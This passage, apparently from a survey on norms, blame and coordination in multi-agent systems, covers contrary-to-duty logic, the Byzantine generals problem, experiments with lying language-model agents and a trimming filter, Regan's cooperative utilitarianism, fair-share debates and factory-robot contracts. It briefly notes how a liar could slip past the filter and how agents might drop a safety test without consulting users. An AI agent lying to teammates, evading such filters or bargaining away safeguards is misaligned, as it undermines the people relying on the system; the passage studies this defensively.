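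Giving the deployer an unconditional duty to know that the checker skipped a test also causes a problem, which Åqvist described in 1967 and Lomuscio and Sergot discuss. Only true statements can be known, so K*p* implies *p*, and in standard deontic logic OK*p* then implies O*p*. If the deployer ought to know that the checker skipped the test, then the checker ought to have skipped it. The conditional obligation O(K*p*/*p*), a duty to know *p* given that *p* is true, avoids this because it compares only worlds where the checker skipped the test, and so does not make skipping it a duty.

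Knowledge in these models also means only that the information is available to the agent. Lomuscio and Sergot, in *Extending interpreted systems with some deontic concepts*, give the example of an agent that has enough information to decipher a message, whether or not it has managed to do so. Similarly, a language model may have a test log in its context showing that the checker skipped the test, and still overlook it. A backup duty works only if its trigger is observable and the agent notices it.

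### The Byzantine generals

In the bit transmission problem, only the receiver may be faulty. If any participant may be faulty, an agent can't be sure that it is working correctly itself. *Communication Modalities* (2024) therefore replaces knowledge with belief, defined as what an agent knows assuming it is working correctly. Correct agents act on these beliefs as they would on knowledge. But if a message's sender could have any kind of fault, the message's content alone is no evidence of whether it is true.

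Even so, agents can sometimes reach agreement by comparing messages from several sources. Lamport, Shostak and Pease described the problem in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) with a commander who sends an order to his lieutenants, any of whom may be traitors, as may the commander. They set two requirements:

- All loyal lieutenants follow the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, they follow the order he sent.

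The lieutenants can tell each other what order they received, but a traitor can lie about it if the messages are unsigned. Agreement despite *f* traitors then requires at least 3*f* + 1 participants in total, so three participants are not enough if one is a traitor.

To see why, consider two situations from the point of view of lieutenant 1:

| | Commander's orders | Lieutenant 2 tells lieutenant 1 | Traitor |
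|---|---|---|---|
| A | "attack" to both | "he told me to retreat" | lieutenant 2 |
| B | "attack" to lieutenant 1, "retreat" to lieutenant 2 | "he told me to retreat" | commander |

Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in A and B, so it must do the same thing in both. In A, the commander is loyal, so lieutenant 1 must attack, and therefore it also attacks in B. By the same reasoning, lieutenant 2 must follow the order it receives from the commander whenever lieutenant 1 reports a different one, so in B it retreats. Both lieutenants are loyal in B, but they follow different orders.

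Lieutenant 1 can tell that somebody is lying, but not who, and so cannot tell whether a duty such as "if the commander is a traitor, retreat" applies. The sender's duty to respond to a false acknowledgement has the same defect.

The problem can be solved with four participants when one is a traitor. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what order it received, then follows the majority of the three orders it has heard, or retreats if there is no majority. If a lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant still has two true reports. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and have the same three reports, so they make the same decision.

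If nobody can forge signatures, three participants are enough. In A, lieutenant 2 can't produce an order to retreat with the commander's signature. In B, it can, and the two contradictory signed orders prove that the commander is the traitor. Both loyal lieutenants can then follow a default rule, such as "retreat". With signed messages, agreement is possible for any number of traitors. Signatures help because they make a violation observable and show who committed it.

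With unsigned messages, a team of three software agents that must agree on something cannot tolerate any faulty agents, a team of four can tolerate one, and a team of seven can tolerate two. These figures assume that every agent can communicate directly with every other. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) describes two further classical results for tolerating *f* faulty agents. Exact agreement takes at least *f* + 1 rounds of messages, and a network with missing links must stay connected after any 2*f* agents are removed.

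### Agreement among language-model agents

The theorem states when a suitable procedure exists, but agents told only to agree may not follow one. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to settle on a number between 0 and 50. Each agent started with a random number and had no reason to prefer any outcome. In each round, each agent sent the others a proposal with a justification and voted on whether to stop. A run succeeded if the honest agents all ended with the same number and one of them had started with it.

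Of 600 runs without liars, only 41.6 percent succeeded. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4 percent of its runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8 percent. The success rate fell from 46.6 percent with four agents to 33.3 percent with 16. Warning the agents that liars might be present reduced Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 percent, even though there were none.

The success rate fell sharply when a single liar joined eight honest agents. Most failed runs reached the 50-round limit without agreement, and the honest agents rarely stopped at an invalid result. Where delay is safe, failing to agree is better than agreeing on an invalid result. The theorem does not explain these failures, since nine participants are more than enough to tolerate one liar. The liars also had to send everyone the same message, unlike the traitorous commander in B.

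Anand and Pappas tested a remedy from the classical theory with 15 honest agents that used Llama-3.2-3B. Before an agent saw the other agents' numbers, an ordinary program removed the highest and lowest ones. If the designer expects at most *f* liars, the program removes *f* numbers from each end. In one test, the program allowed for six liars, and the researchers ran each setting ten times:

| Actual number of liars | Agreement without the filter | Agreement with the filter |
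|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

All these settings are within the classical limit, which allows seven liars alongside 15 honest agents. The filter needs only an upper limit on the number of liars, not their identities. This matters because, as Lee and colleagues note, an agent alone cannot tell trustworthy messages from Byzantine ones. A duty to discard extreme values applies in every round, so no violation has to trigger it.

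The perfect scores probably overstate how well the filter would do against a serious attack. The liars did not know about the filter, and they had instructions to push towards the ends of the range, which is what it removes. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a liar could evade the filter by proposing numbers within the honest agents' range. The filter also added little in a second, densely connected network, where the agents agreed most of the time without it with up to four liars.

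Both experiments used small models, far weaker than the leading ones of 2026, so the failure rates are weak evidence about stronger agents. Neither tested liars that send different messages to different agents, the behaviour that makes the classical problem hard. Still, the improvement with the filter suggests that it is sensible to let language models propose answers while an ordinary program with known guarantees exchanges the messages and decides when the team has agreed.

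## Two players and two buttons: what to do when others will not cooperate

An agent that knows its partner has not done its part still has to decide what to do. It could carry on with its own half of the plan, or it could do whatever works best without the partner. Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, uses a small game to show that neither policy is reliable. The two players, Whiff and Poof, each have a button that they can push or leave alone, and neither can influence the other's choice. The numbers measure how good the resulting state of the world is overall:

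| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff does not push** | 0 | 6 |

Regan writes for utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences, but the problem arises for any group with a shared aim.

### Doing what is best, and doing one's part

Act-utilitarianism requires each player to do whatever has the best consequences in the circumstances, which include what the other player does. Both players satisfy this rule if they both push, but they also satisfy it if neither pushes, because either player pushing alone would reduce the value of the outcome from 6 to 0. Both can therefore follow the rule and still miss the best outcome.

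The philosopher J. L. Mackie thought that sensible players of goodwill who know this about each other would obviously both push. Regan agrees that they should, but argues that they would be relying on common sense and not on the act-utilitarian rule, which requires Whiff not to push if Poof does not, for whatever reason.

Regan uses a second game to answer another possible argument for pushing, which is that players in identical positions must do the same thing, and the best thing they can both do is push. The second game is worth 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one does and 0 if neither does. The players' positions are still identical, but the best outcome requires them to act differently.

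The opposite rule is to do one's part in the best plan for everyone. If both players follow it in the original game, the outcome is 10. If Poof does not push, Whiff pushes anyway, and the outcome is 0, the worst possible.

Regan wants a theory that he calls adaptable. Its followers, whoever and however many they are, should together produce the best outcome they can, given what everyone else does. Act-utilitarianism guarantees this for a single follower, and the joint-plan rule guarantees it only if everyone follows it.

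### Why a rule about acts is not enough

Regan proves that no theory can be adaptable if satisfying it depends only on which act an agent performs. The proof uses the same game:

1. Suppose there is such a theory, T. Whatever Poof does, T permits Whiff at least one of the two acts, and Whiff satisfies T by performing a permitted one.
2. If T is adaptable, each follower must do what is best given the other player's act. Otherwise that follower could improve the outcome alone, and the followers as a group would not have done their best.
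3. So if Poof does not push, the only act that T can permit Whiff is not pushing. The same is true of Poof if Whiff does not push.
4. If neither pushes, both therefore satisfy T. But the outcome is 6 and they could have produced 10, so T is not adaptable.

A perfect method for finding the right act would not help. Both players could apply it without error, learn that not pushing is right given what the other does, and still end up at 6.

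The proof does not cover some odd theories. One requires a player whose partner does not push to leave the button alone too, and to move a finger farther from it than the partner does. Two players cannot both do this, so they cannot both satisfy the theory in the outcome worth 6. Regan dismisses such theories as gimmicks, since the position of a finger makes no difference to the outcome. But they show that an adaptable theory has to require something besides the choice between pushing and not pushing. His own theory has requirements for how the agents decide.

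### Regan's rule

Regan calls his theory cooperative utilitarianism. Under it, each agent ought to cooperate, with whoever else is cooperating, to produce the best consequences possible given how the non-cooperators behave. An agent who follows the theory must be willing to take part. It must also identify the others who are willing and able, find out what the rest will do, work out the best joint response to them, and do its part in that response.

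What Whiff should do depends on what kind of partner Poof is. For these cases, Regan assumes that self-interest favours not pushing:

| Poof | What Whiff should do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| is willing, understands the game and knows that Whiff is willing | push | 10 |
| is selfish and does not push | not push | 6 |
| means well, but thinks that only Whiff should push | not push | 6 |
| means well, but thinks that Whiff is selfish and will not push | not push | 6 |
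| is selfish, but pushes because he misjudges his own interests | push | 10 |

The players cooperate only in the first row. In the last row, they get the best outcome by luck, because Poof is not trying to achieve anything with Whiff. In the second row, neither player pushes, so an observer who saw only the buttons could not tell the players apart, but Regan holds that Poof alone is responsible for the failure.

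The rule amounts to act-utilitarianism when nobody else is willing to cooperate, and to the best joint plan when everybody is. When only some are willing, it replaces a long list of backup duties like those of the sea patrol, but the agents have to derive each duty themselves as needed.

### How cooperators identify one another

The guarantee depends on the followers recognising one another. If Whiff and Poof could both follow the rule while each wrongly took the other for a non-cooperator, neither would push, and they would be back at 6. But this requirement looks circular, because Poof counts as a cooperator only if he correctly identifies Whiff as one, which depends in turn on whether Whiff correctly identifies Poof.

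Regan tries several procedures that fail. In the simplest, each agent identifies the others who are willing to cooperate, works out the best plan for the group and acts on it. But a willing Poof may get the plan wrong and not push, while Whiff pushes and the outcome is 0. Regan then adds a step at which each agent checks the others for mistakes. At this step, Poof can wrongly conclude that Whiff has made a mistake, stop counting him as a cooperator and not push. Whiff has already found Poof's earlier work to be correct, so he pushes. A further check would catch Poof's new mistake but could introduce another, so each check would need one more after it, without end. A check that also covered mistakes made during that same check would be circular.

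The procedure that works starts with everyone and removes people:

1. Treat all other agents as cooperators, except those who will not act on their own conclusions or will break off the procedure improperly.
2. Find out how the excluded agents behave, and work out the best plan for everyone else.
3. If any remaining agent has made a mistake so far, exclude that agent and return to step 2.
4. If any remaining agent is going round again, exclude those who are not and return to step 2.
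5. If all the remaining agents are stopping, do your part in the plan.

Step 4 solves the problem of late mistakes, because nobody acts while a supposed partner is still deliberating. Regan proves that agents who follow the procedure correctly never exclude one another, finish in a finite number of steps, and produce the best outcome available to them as a group.

Once only correct followers of the procedure remain, they may stop or repeat it, and either is right as long as they all do the same. Regan concedes that the procedure cannot explain how they all come to make the same choice. It therefore assumes a little of the coordination it was meant to provide, though he argues that any plausible theory of this type will have a similar gap.

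A bigger limitation is that "find out" here means only "form a correct belief", by any means. The proof covers agents who identify their partners correctly, not agents who merely try to, and the bit transmission problem shows that agents may lack the evidence they need. As a practical shortcut, Regan advises agents to judge who seems willing to cooperate, estimate what the others will do, and do their part. Often an agent needs to know only how many people will take part, not who they are, as in another of his examples, where a project needs at least 60 of 100 people.

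In the button game, if Whiff is unsure whether Poof will push, it can compare the average value of each choice. If Poof will push with probability *p*, pushing is worth 10*p* on average and not pushing is worth 6(1 − *p*), so Whiff should push if *p* is above 3/8. Poof can make the same calculation about Whiff, so if each thinks the other's probability of pushing is below 3/8, neither will push, even if both are willing to cooperate.

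Regan also considers a perverse Poof, who is willing to cooperate only if Whiff believes that he is not. Whatever Whiff believes about Poof's willingness is then false, so Whiff cannot follow the rule. Regan has no settled answer, but he expects such cases to be rare. Another objection is that this deliberation takes time and effort, which the definition of adaptability ignores. Regan thinks this weakens his case only slightly. That may be fair for a theory of what is right, but an agent with little time to act would need the shortcut.

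### The duties of a group and of its members

Regan's game suggests that a pair can fail even when each member has done what was individually required. Logicians have made this precise. John Horty's *Group Oughts* (2001) extends the logic of what an agent ought to do to groups, and *The irreducibility of collective obligations* (Tamminga and Hindriks, 2019) builds on his work. In the 2019 paper's models, every outcome is either ideal or not. One action dominates another if it does at least as well whatever everyone else does, and better in at least one case. An agent or a group fulfils its obligation by choosing an action that no other available action dominates.

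Seaside rescues illustrate the results. In one, Angela and Bob can save a drowning man if they both swim or both take a motorised dinghy, but not if they choose differently. Neither option dominates the other for Angela, so she fulfils her individual obligation either way, and so does Bob. If she swims and he takes the dinghy, the man drowns and the pair has failed, even though both have fulfilled their individual obligations.

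The reverse can happen if each of them could save the man without the other, Angela by swimming and Bob by boat. Swimming dominates for Angela because it saves the man whatever Bob does. If she stays on the beach and Bob takes the boat, the pair fulfils its obligation even though Angela fails hers.

She may still have acted correctly, because the two may have agreed that only Bob would go. Tamminga and Hindriks therefore distinguish an individual obligation from a member obligation, which is to do one's part in a plan that the group has adopted. They draw here on earlier work by Tamminga and Hein Duijf. A plan is closed if every mixture of the individual actions it permits is also part of the plan. "We both swim or we both take the dinghy" is not closed, because Angela could swim while Bob takes the dinghy, each doing something the plan permits. If a group with a closed plan fails, at least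 one member has broken a member obligation. But members can also break their obligations without the group failing. If the plan is for both to swim and both take the dinghy instead, they still save the man.

This logic is less helpful to the member whose partner has failed. If only the outcome worth 10 counts as ideal in Regan's game, pushing is dominant, so Whiff ought to push even when Poof will not. This happens because the logic then treats the outcomes worth 6 and 0 as equal. If it compared the actual numbers, neither act would dominate, and Whiff could do either. Dominance considers everything Poof might do, whereas Regan's rule responds to what he does. A member obligation doesn't help either, because if the plan was for both to push, Whiff's part is still to push after Poof has abandoned it.

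Another seaside example shows why it matters who is still cooperating. Angela is an excellent swimmer, Bob is a moderate one, and Charlotte swims badly but is the only one who can operate the dinghy. Angela and Bob can save the man by swimming, and Bob and Charlotte can save him with the dinghy. As a pair, Angela and Bob ought to swim, but Bob and Charlotte ought not to, even though Bob belongs to both pairs. The group of three has no obligation either way.

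If Angela walks off, Bob and Charlotte should use the dinghy under Regan's rule, because they are the remaining cooperators and it is their best plan. If all three are willing to cooperate, they have two equally good plans and must choose the same one. In Regan's procedure, each agent picks a tentative plan, and they start again until their choices match. He admits this is far from practical in most cases, and here it would certainly take too long to save the drowning man.

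### When one of two rescuers leaves

Pushing a button takes Whiff little effort, but making up for someone else's failure can be a burden. Suppose two children are drowning and two adults are nearby, each able to save both. A fair division is for each adult to save one child. One adult walks away, and the other saves one child and could still save the second.

Regan's rule requires the second rescue if it leads to the best outcome. Under the rule, the adult who left is simply a non-cooperator, and the burden on the one who stayed counts only as part of the overall outcome. Many philosophers think this leaves out a question of fairness. Their subject is partial compliance theory, which Kugelberg and Stemplowska's *Partial Compliance Theory* describes as the study of moral requirements that take other people's non-compliance into account.

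According to the summary in *Fair Shares and Others Responsibilities* (2008), Liam Murphy holds that people must do the share that would be theirs if everyone complied, and no more, because it would be unfair to make them bear further burdens when others behave badly. In the case of the two children, the remaining adult may therefore stop after helping one. The paper objects that those who still need help can make the same complaint. The second child should not have to suffer for the absent adult's failure either, and has far more to lose.

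David Miller reaches a conclusion close to Murphy's by a different argument. He argues that the primary responsibility does not pass from those who default to those who comply, so the second child remains the absent adult's responsibility. Anja Karnein accepts that the responsibility stays where it was and that taking up the slack can be unfair, but she argues that what the remaining adult owes the child is a separate question from what is fair between the two adults. In several circumstances, she argues, there is a duty to do more than one's share despite the unfairness.

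Finley's *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* develops a similar position from the defaulter's side. Someone who fails to help wrongs both the person in need and whoever has to do the extra work. Finley calls the second wrong "burden dumping", and this seems the best account of what is unfair in the example. The remaining adult has a legitimate complaint against the adult who left, but letting the child drown does nothing to address it.

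Another dispute is whether people may be forced to do more than their fair share. Stemplowska describes Miller as holding that they have a humanitarian obligation to do more, but not an enforceable one. On that view, a bystander could criticise the remaining adult for stopping but could not compel a second rescue. Stemplowska defends what she calls the responsive view, on which people have a duty, under certain conditions, to take up the slack, and others may enforce it. She also asks whether people who do less than their own share may coerce others to do more. For the collective problems she considers, such as climate change and global poverty, she argues that the duty is always enforceable.

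An advantage of the fair-share view is its clear limit. If ten adults could save ten children and nine leave, Murphy still requires the last adult to save only one. Those who reject this view have to say when the last adult may stop, as each rescue becomes more exhausting and dangerous. Finley deliberately leaves open how much slack people must take up. *The limits of nonideal duties* finds that defences of slack-taking tend to omit an account of how much is required. It argues that fair shares can supply one, and that on a more generous reading Murphy's view may support duties to third parties at least as extensive as the duty to take up the slack.

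One plausible limit on the remaining adult's duty is what they would have owed if they had been alone from the start. Someone who comes across two drowning children alone and can safely save both must do so. It is hard to see why the brief presence of a second adult should reduce that duty. A lone passer-by might not have to attempt the second rescue if it would put their own life at serious risk, and the other adult's departure doesn't change that. Even if both children are saved, the adult who left is still answerable to the other for the extra burden.

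## Two factory robots: repairing a violation and assigning blame

The two adults at the water had not agreed in advance what either would owe if the other left, but designers of machines that work together can settle this in a contract. *Synchronous Agents, Verification, and Blame* (Kharraz, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2023) presents a formal language for contracts between two parties, with rules for what they owe after a violation and who gets the blame.

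The example has two robots, 0 and 1, on a factory floor. When a package arrives, they must lift it together and put it on a shelf. Between packages, each may go to its charger. A robot that does not help lift a package gets one more chance.

### Norms for actions that need both robots

Time passes in steps. In each step, each robot attempts a set of actions, and an action succeeds only if both robots attempt it. This is literally true of lifting. For charging, robot 1 "attempts" robot 0's action simply by not getting in its way. The language has three basic norms, where *p* is the robot that bears the norm and *a* is the action:

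| Norm | Name | The robots meet it if |
|---|---|---|
| O_p(*a*) | obligation | both attempt *a* |
| F_p(*a*) | prohibition | at least one does not attempt *a* |
| P_p(*a*) | permission | *p* does not attempt *a*, or both do |

Permission here is a right against the other party. If robot 0 goes to its charger, robot 1 must not block it. In most deontic logics, permission is only the absence of a prohibition.

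The contract *C* ▶ *C*′ means that *C* applies first, and if the robots violate *C*, then *C*′ applies. *C*′ is the reparation. The robots violate the contract as a whole only if they violate *C*′ too. Robot 0's lifting clause is:

O_0(lift) ▶ O_0(lift)

The clause takes effect in the step after robot 0's sensor detects a package. Robot 1 has a matching clause that depends on its own sensor.

### Robot 1 declines twice

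Kharraz and colleagues give a trace, which is a record of what each robot attempts in each step:

| Step | Robot 0 | Robot 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | lets both charge | lets both charge | both meet the charging norms |
| 1 | detects a package | does nothing | robot 0's duty to lift takes effect |
| 2 | tries to lift | does nothing | O_0(lift) goes unmet, so the second chance begins |
| 3 | tries to lift | does nothing | O_0(lift) goes unmet again, which violates the contract |

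Robot 0 has done all it can, but it can't meet its obligation because lifting takes two robots. Robot 1 has no lifting obligation of its own in this trace, since its sensor detected nothing in step 1. A monitor that recorded only whose obligation went unmet would therefore blame robot 0, which is why violation and blame need separate definitions.

A robot gets the blame for an unmet obligation of its own if it did not attempt the action. It gets the blame for the other robot's unmet obligation if the other attempted the action and it did not. For O_0(lift), this gives:

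| Robot 0 tries | Robot 1 tries | Obligation | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | met | nobody |
| yes | no | unmet | robot 1 |
| no | yes | unmet | robot 0 |
| no | no | unmet | robot 0 |

Robot 1 gets no blame in the last row because robot 0 didn't try, which already made the lift impossible and released robot 1 from its duty to help. If both robots attempt a forbidden action, only the one under the prohibition gets the blame, even though the action needed both robots to succeed. A robot that blocks a permitted action gets the blame for blocking it.

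In the trace, robot 1 is to blame for both failed lifts and for the violation of the contract. But if robot 0 gives up after step 2, it gets all the blame for *C* ▶ *C*′, even though robot 1 has declined twice, because that blame depends only on who fails at *C*′.

This keeps robot 0 from giving up on its partner after one failure, though it seems harsh. *Distributing Collective Obligation* argues similarly that, in groups of people, a member is not excused just because they reasonably believe the others will not do their part. Trying again has very little downside for robot 0. But if lifting one side of a heavy package could tip it over, the designer would need a different reparation, such as a duty to step back and call a person.

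The rules also need a record of attempts, because a log of successful lifts would look the same whether robot 0, robot 1 or both had not tried.

### Violations that are nobody's fault, and a score for each robot

Sometimes a contract leaves the robots no way to comply. Suppose one clause requires robot 0 to lift and then forbids robot 1 from sounding the horn. Another requires robot 0 to log the package or, if it doesn't, to sound the horn in the next step. If both robots lift and robot 0 does not log the package, the contract both requires and forbids sounding the horn in the next step. Kharraz and colleagues call this a conflict, because every possible next step violates the contract. They blame neither robot for the result, which is more the fault of whoever wrote the two clauses.

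Both robots can also be to blame at once. If robot 0 has two duties in the same step, it may neglect one while robot 1 fails to help with the other.

A verdict on the final violation leaves out any mistakes that the robots repaired. The language therefore keeps a score for each robot, which goes up by one whenever that robot is to blame for an unmet norm:

| What happens after robot 0 detects a package | Contract | Robot 0's score | Robot 1's score |
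|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 0 misses the first lift, then both lift | not violated | 1 | 0 |
| Robot 0 tries twice, robot 1 declines twice | violated | 0 | 2 |
| Robot 1 declines, then robot 0 gives up | violated | 1 | 1 |

Kharraz and colleagues give the score in the first row, and the scores in the other rows follow from their rule. In the last row, the score is arguably fairer than the verdict because it still reflects robot 1's earlier refusal. But it treats all mistakes as equally serious, as did the plain count of violations that ranked the sea patrol's worlds badly. It also doesn't measure a share of responsibility, which requires other methods, discussed with the next case.

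### Why second chances have to run out

A lenient designer might write "lift the package, and if you do not, this whole contract applies again". The robot could then refuse forever without violating the contract, because a violation would require it to miss every chance, and it always has another. This is a form of what philosophers call the procrastination dilemma.

Pace and Schneider, in *Challenges in the Specification of Full Contracts*, describe the same defect in a contract that requires John to pay eventually for a service. The contract sets no deadline, so there is never a moment when he has to pay.

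Kharraz and colleagues therefore forbid a contract from restarting itself as its own reparation, unless a guard, which is a pattern of events, limits how long the contract applies. The guard ends the series of second chances, but under their definitions a robot that declined every time still hasn't violated the contract when the guard expires. A fixed number of chances, as in the lifting clause, is safer.

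Even the lifting clause can be abused somewhat. It resets with each package, so a robot could decline the first lift of every package and never violate the contract. Its score would keep rising, so a designer could set a limit on the score.

A reparation also needs a definite starting point. Pace and Schneider imagine a law under which everyone must submit one form on Monday and another on Tuesday, except when officials prevent it. John spends Monday on the beach, and the police arrest him at midnight. His lawyer argues that officials stopped him from completing the sequence. Pace and Schneider propose that a contract should fail as soon as nobody can satisfy it, so John is guilty from Monday. The robots' contract works the same way, and Kharraz and colleagues prove that each violation occurs at exactly one moment.

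### What it costs to check a contract

To check a contract, Kharraz and colleagues turn it into an automaton, a machine that reads a trace step by step and moves to a "violated" state if the robots break the contract. The automaton grows in proportion to the contract unless the contract includes conditions such as "after a package arrives", in which case the automaton can grow exponentially.

The designer also describes each robot as a machine with a finite number of states. A program combines the two robots with the contract and checks whether they can ever reach the "violated" state. The time this takes grows with the square of the automaton's size, and so exponentially with the length of the contract in the worst case. Another version of the automaton has separate end states for blame on robot 0, on robot 1, on both and on neither. The designer can use it to check, before the robots start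 work, whether robot 1 could ever be at fault.

This advance check is not available for agents built on language models, but a monitor could still run the automaton on what they actually do. Once the automaton is built, this takes only one transition per step.

### Chains of reparations

Governatori and Rotolo (2006), in *Logic of Violations*, write a duty and its reparations as a single chain. The chain *A* ⊗ *B* ⊗ *C* means that *A* is obligatory, that *B* is obligatory if *A* does not happen, and that *C* is obligatory if *B* does not happen either. When a duty is violated, the next one guides what to do but does not cancel the violated duty. The chain therefore differs from "*A*, *B* or *C*", which would make all three equally good.

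The logic distinguishes three kinds of situation. A situation is ideal if the agent does *A*, sub-ideal if the agent does not do *A* but fulfils a later duty in the chain, and non-ideal if the agent fulfils no duty in the chain. *A Reduction in Violation Logic* (Lang 2020) translates a substantial part of this logic into classical modal logic, so it may need fewer special formal tools than it first seemed to.

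The chains don't represent time and they drop repetitions, so "lift ⊗ lift" means the same as "lift" and can't express the robot's second chance to lift. A designer would have to write "lift in step 2 ⊗ lift in step 3". The chains also have no rule for assigning blame.

A more important difference is that Governatori and Rotolo have a rule that combines separate norms into chains. If one norm requires *A* and another requires *B* when *A* does not happen, the rule produces *A* ⊗ *B*. Without this rule, someone who did *B* instead of *A* would count as having broken the norm for *A* without repairing the violation.

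The rule is convenient, but it treats every duty that follows a violation as a repair. In the software team, it would combine "the checker must test the change" with "if the checker does not test it, the deployer must alert a person". The alert would count as a repair of the missing test, even though nobody has tested the change. Governatori later acknowledged that some of these duties may not compensate for the violation. Designers should state which responses count as repairs.

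### Whether a repaired violation counts as compliance

If robot 1 declines once and then lifts, the contract counts as satisfied, and only the score shows that anything went wrong. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, calls such a case "weakly compliant" and uses an invented privacy law to show why the distinction matters:

1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
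2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before looking at it makes up for collecting it.
3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

A company without a court order collects both kinds of information, then destroys the personal information unread. This makes up for collecting the personal information, but the company never had permission to collect it, so it had no right to collect the medical information either. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, and all agreed.

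He then translates the law into linear temporal logic, a standard language for checking software, and gets the opposite answer. In his translation, "collecting personal information is permitted" becomes "someone collects personal information at some point". The company's illegal act makes this true, so collecting the medical information seems legal as well. Governatori concedes that the translation is naive and that others might work. But he suspects the problem will recur in any logic that treats a repaired violation as a legal situation and counts an act as permitted if it occurs in at least one legal situation.

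The same mistake could easily happen in the software team. Suppose the checker skips a test and makes up for it by running it the next day. If another rule lets changes that are exempt from testing skip human review, this change should not qualify. A system that recorded only "compliant" or "not compliant" might let it skip review anyway.

A repair may also come too late for a safety property. A package that leaves the floor one step late does no harm, but if an untested change reached users yesterday, testing it today cannot undo the violation of the safety requirement.

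### When the other party can choose the response

In the robots' contract, the reparation takes effect automatically. Dong, van der Torre and Yu (2025), in *Contrary-to-Duty Rights*, consider what rights a violation might give the other party instead. They use the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's distinction between a claim, which corresponds to someone else's duty, and a power, which is the ability to change who owes what. If a tenant has not paid the rent by the first of the month, a lease could provide for any of these:

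| Right | Effect |
|---|---|
| automatic claim | the tenant owes a late fee at once |
| power to recognise a violation | the tenant owes the fee only if the landlord decides to treat the missed payment as a violation |
| joint power to revise the duty | landlord and tenant can move the due date to the tenth, and the tenant owes no fee |

Once the landlord has recognised the violation, the landlord and tenant can no longer revise that month's due date. If they revise it first, the landlord cannot penalise the tenant for missing the old one.

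In a longer example, a budget freeze makes a city late in paying a contractor for renovating a park. The contractor can demand compensation, wait, or agree on a new deadline with the city. An AI agent for each side weighs the reasons. With the weights in the example, a 30-day extension beats both compensation and waiting. Extensions of 14 and 30 days are both acceptable, and fairness to the contractor favours 14. The weights are illustrative, and the researchers leave the formal semantics and a fuller implementation to future work.

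A power to revise the contract would help a robot with an empty battery. Under the original contract, the robot's second chance comes in the next step, so it would miss that too. With this power, the robots could agree to lift the package after the battery has charged.

Agents might revise a duty that protects someone else. For example, the checker and the deployer might agree to drop a test without consulting the users who need it. A designer could let agents renegotiate deadlines but should not let them change safety requirements. Giving the other agent the power to recognise violations has a related weakness, because the system records no violation if that agent prefers to wait. A separate monitor would then have to keep track of what happened.

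### From a group's duty to an individual's

If robot 0 did its part and the lift failed, robot 1 must be at fault, but this reasoning can't identify who is at fault among three or more agents. *Organizational Structure and Responsibility* (Royakkers, Grossi and Dignum, 2006) connects a group's duty to its members through a plan. The plan divides the group's goal into tasks, orders them, and assigns each to a role. An agent that takes on a role becomes obligated to do that role's tasks. The member obligations that Tamminga and Hindriks describe depend on a plan in a similar way.

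Royakkers and colleagues then distinguish several kinds of responsibility:

- An agent has **task-based responsibility** for a task if the plan assigns the task to its role.
- It has **social responsibility** if, in addition, the task has become impossible or less likely to succeed.
- It has **causal responsibility** if its own action makes the task impossible or less likely to succeed.
- It is **blameworthy** for a task of its own if it knew that it had the task and was able to do it. It is blameworthy for causing a failure if it knew what its action would do.

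Suppose the software checker crashes before running the test and the deployer, unaware of this, releases the change. The checker is socially responsible for the missing test but not blameworthy, because it could not run the test. The deployer is causally responsible for the release but not blameworthy either. If the checker had delegated the test to another program, that program would have become obliged to run it, but the checker would still have answered to the organisation for the result.

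These definitions also give a reason to doubt that robot 1 is to blame. Its sensor registered nothing, so it may not have known that there was a package to lift. Kharraz and colleagues deliberately leave out intention and moral responsibility, and blame robot 1 because its inaction caused the violation. Royakkers and colleagues would call it blameworthy only if it knew about its task.

They would probably also look at robot 0. In their model, an agent must pass on information if its role has a coordination link to another agent's role, the other agent needs the information to do its task, and the first agent can check the information. Robot 0 had detected the package, so if such a link existed, it should have told robot 1, but the contract contains no such duty.

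### When the plan assigns the task to nobody

The sea patrol's fourth norm required "one of the three agents" to report an intruder that nobody had intercepted. If nobody reports it, no agent can be blameworthy under these definitions, because no plan assigned the report to a particular role and so no agent has task-based responsibility for it.

Causal responsibility does not solve this problem, because it requires that an agent's conduct make the failure certain or more likely whatever the others do. The drone's silence does not make the report impossible while the boat and the helicopter can still report, and the same is true of each of the others. If all three let the last opportunity pass at the same moment, it is hard to hold any one of them causally responsible. One agent's silence clearly makes the failure certain only if the other two have already lost contact with headquarters.

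One remedy is a duty to make a plan, but some agent must bear that duty too. Royakkers and colleagues note that a group must also coordinate planning, assigning tasks and preparing for failure, which leads to an infinite regress. In practice, a designer can stop the regress by naming one agent, or a person, who must assign any task that has no owner.

*Group Norms for Multi-Agent Organisations* (Aldewereld, Dignum and Vasconcelos, 2016) recommends that every group norm specify whom it addresses, who must act and who is responsible. These can be different agents. For example, a law that children under 16 must attend school addresses the children, who also have to act, but the parents are blamed if the children don't attend. The actor can be each member individually, a representative or the group as a whole, and so can the responsible party, which gives nine combinations.

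For the patrol's report, the choice affects safety as well as blame:

| Who must report | Who is responsible | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| any one of the three | all three together | each has a reason to check that someone has reported, but an agent that could not report shares the blame |
| the boat | the boat | it is clear who failed, but nobody else has to notice if the boat breaks down |
| the boat | the helicopter | the helicopter has to make sure that the boat reports |

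Making the helicopter responsible is probably the safest of these options, because if the boat fails, another agent still has a duty to respond. This works only if the helicopter can find out whether the boat has reported. The helicopter should also have a duty to send the report itself if the boat has not.

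## A failed run by a team of language models: finding the agent responsible

The factory robots' contract sets out in advance what each robot must do and who is to blame if a lift fails. Teams of language models often have no such contract. When a team fails, its developers have to work out from the records which agent was responsible and at which step, a task known as failure attribution.

### Four agents and a mailing list that did not exist

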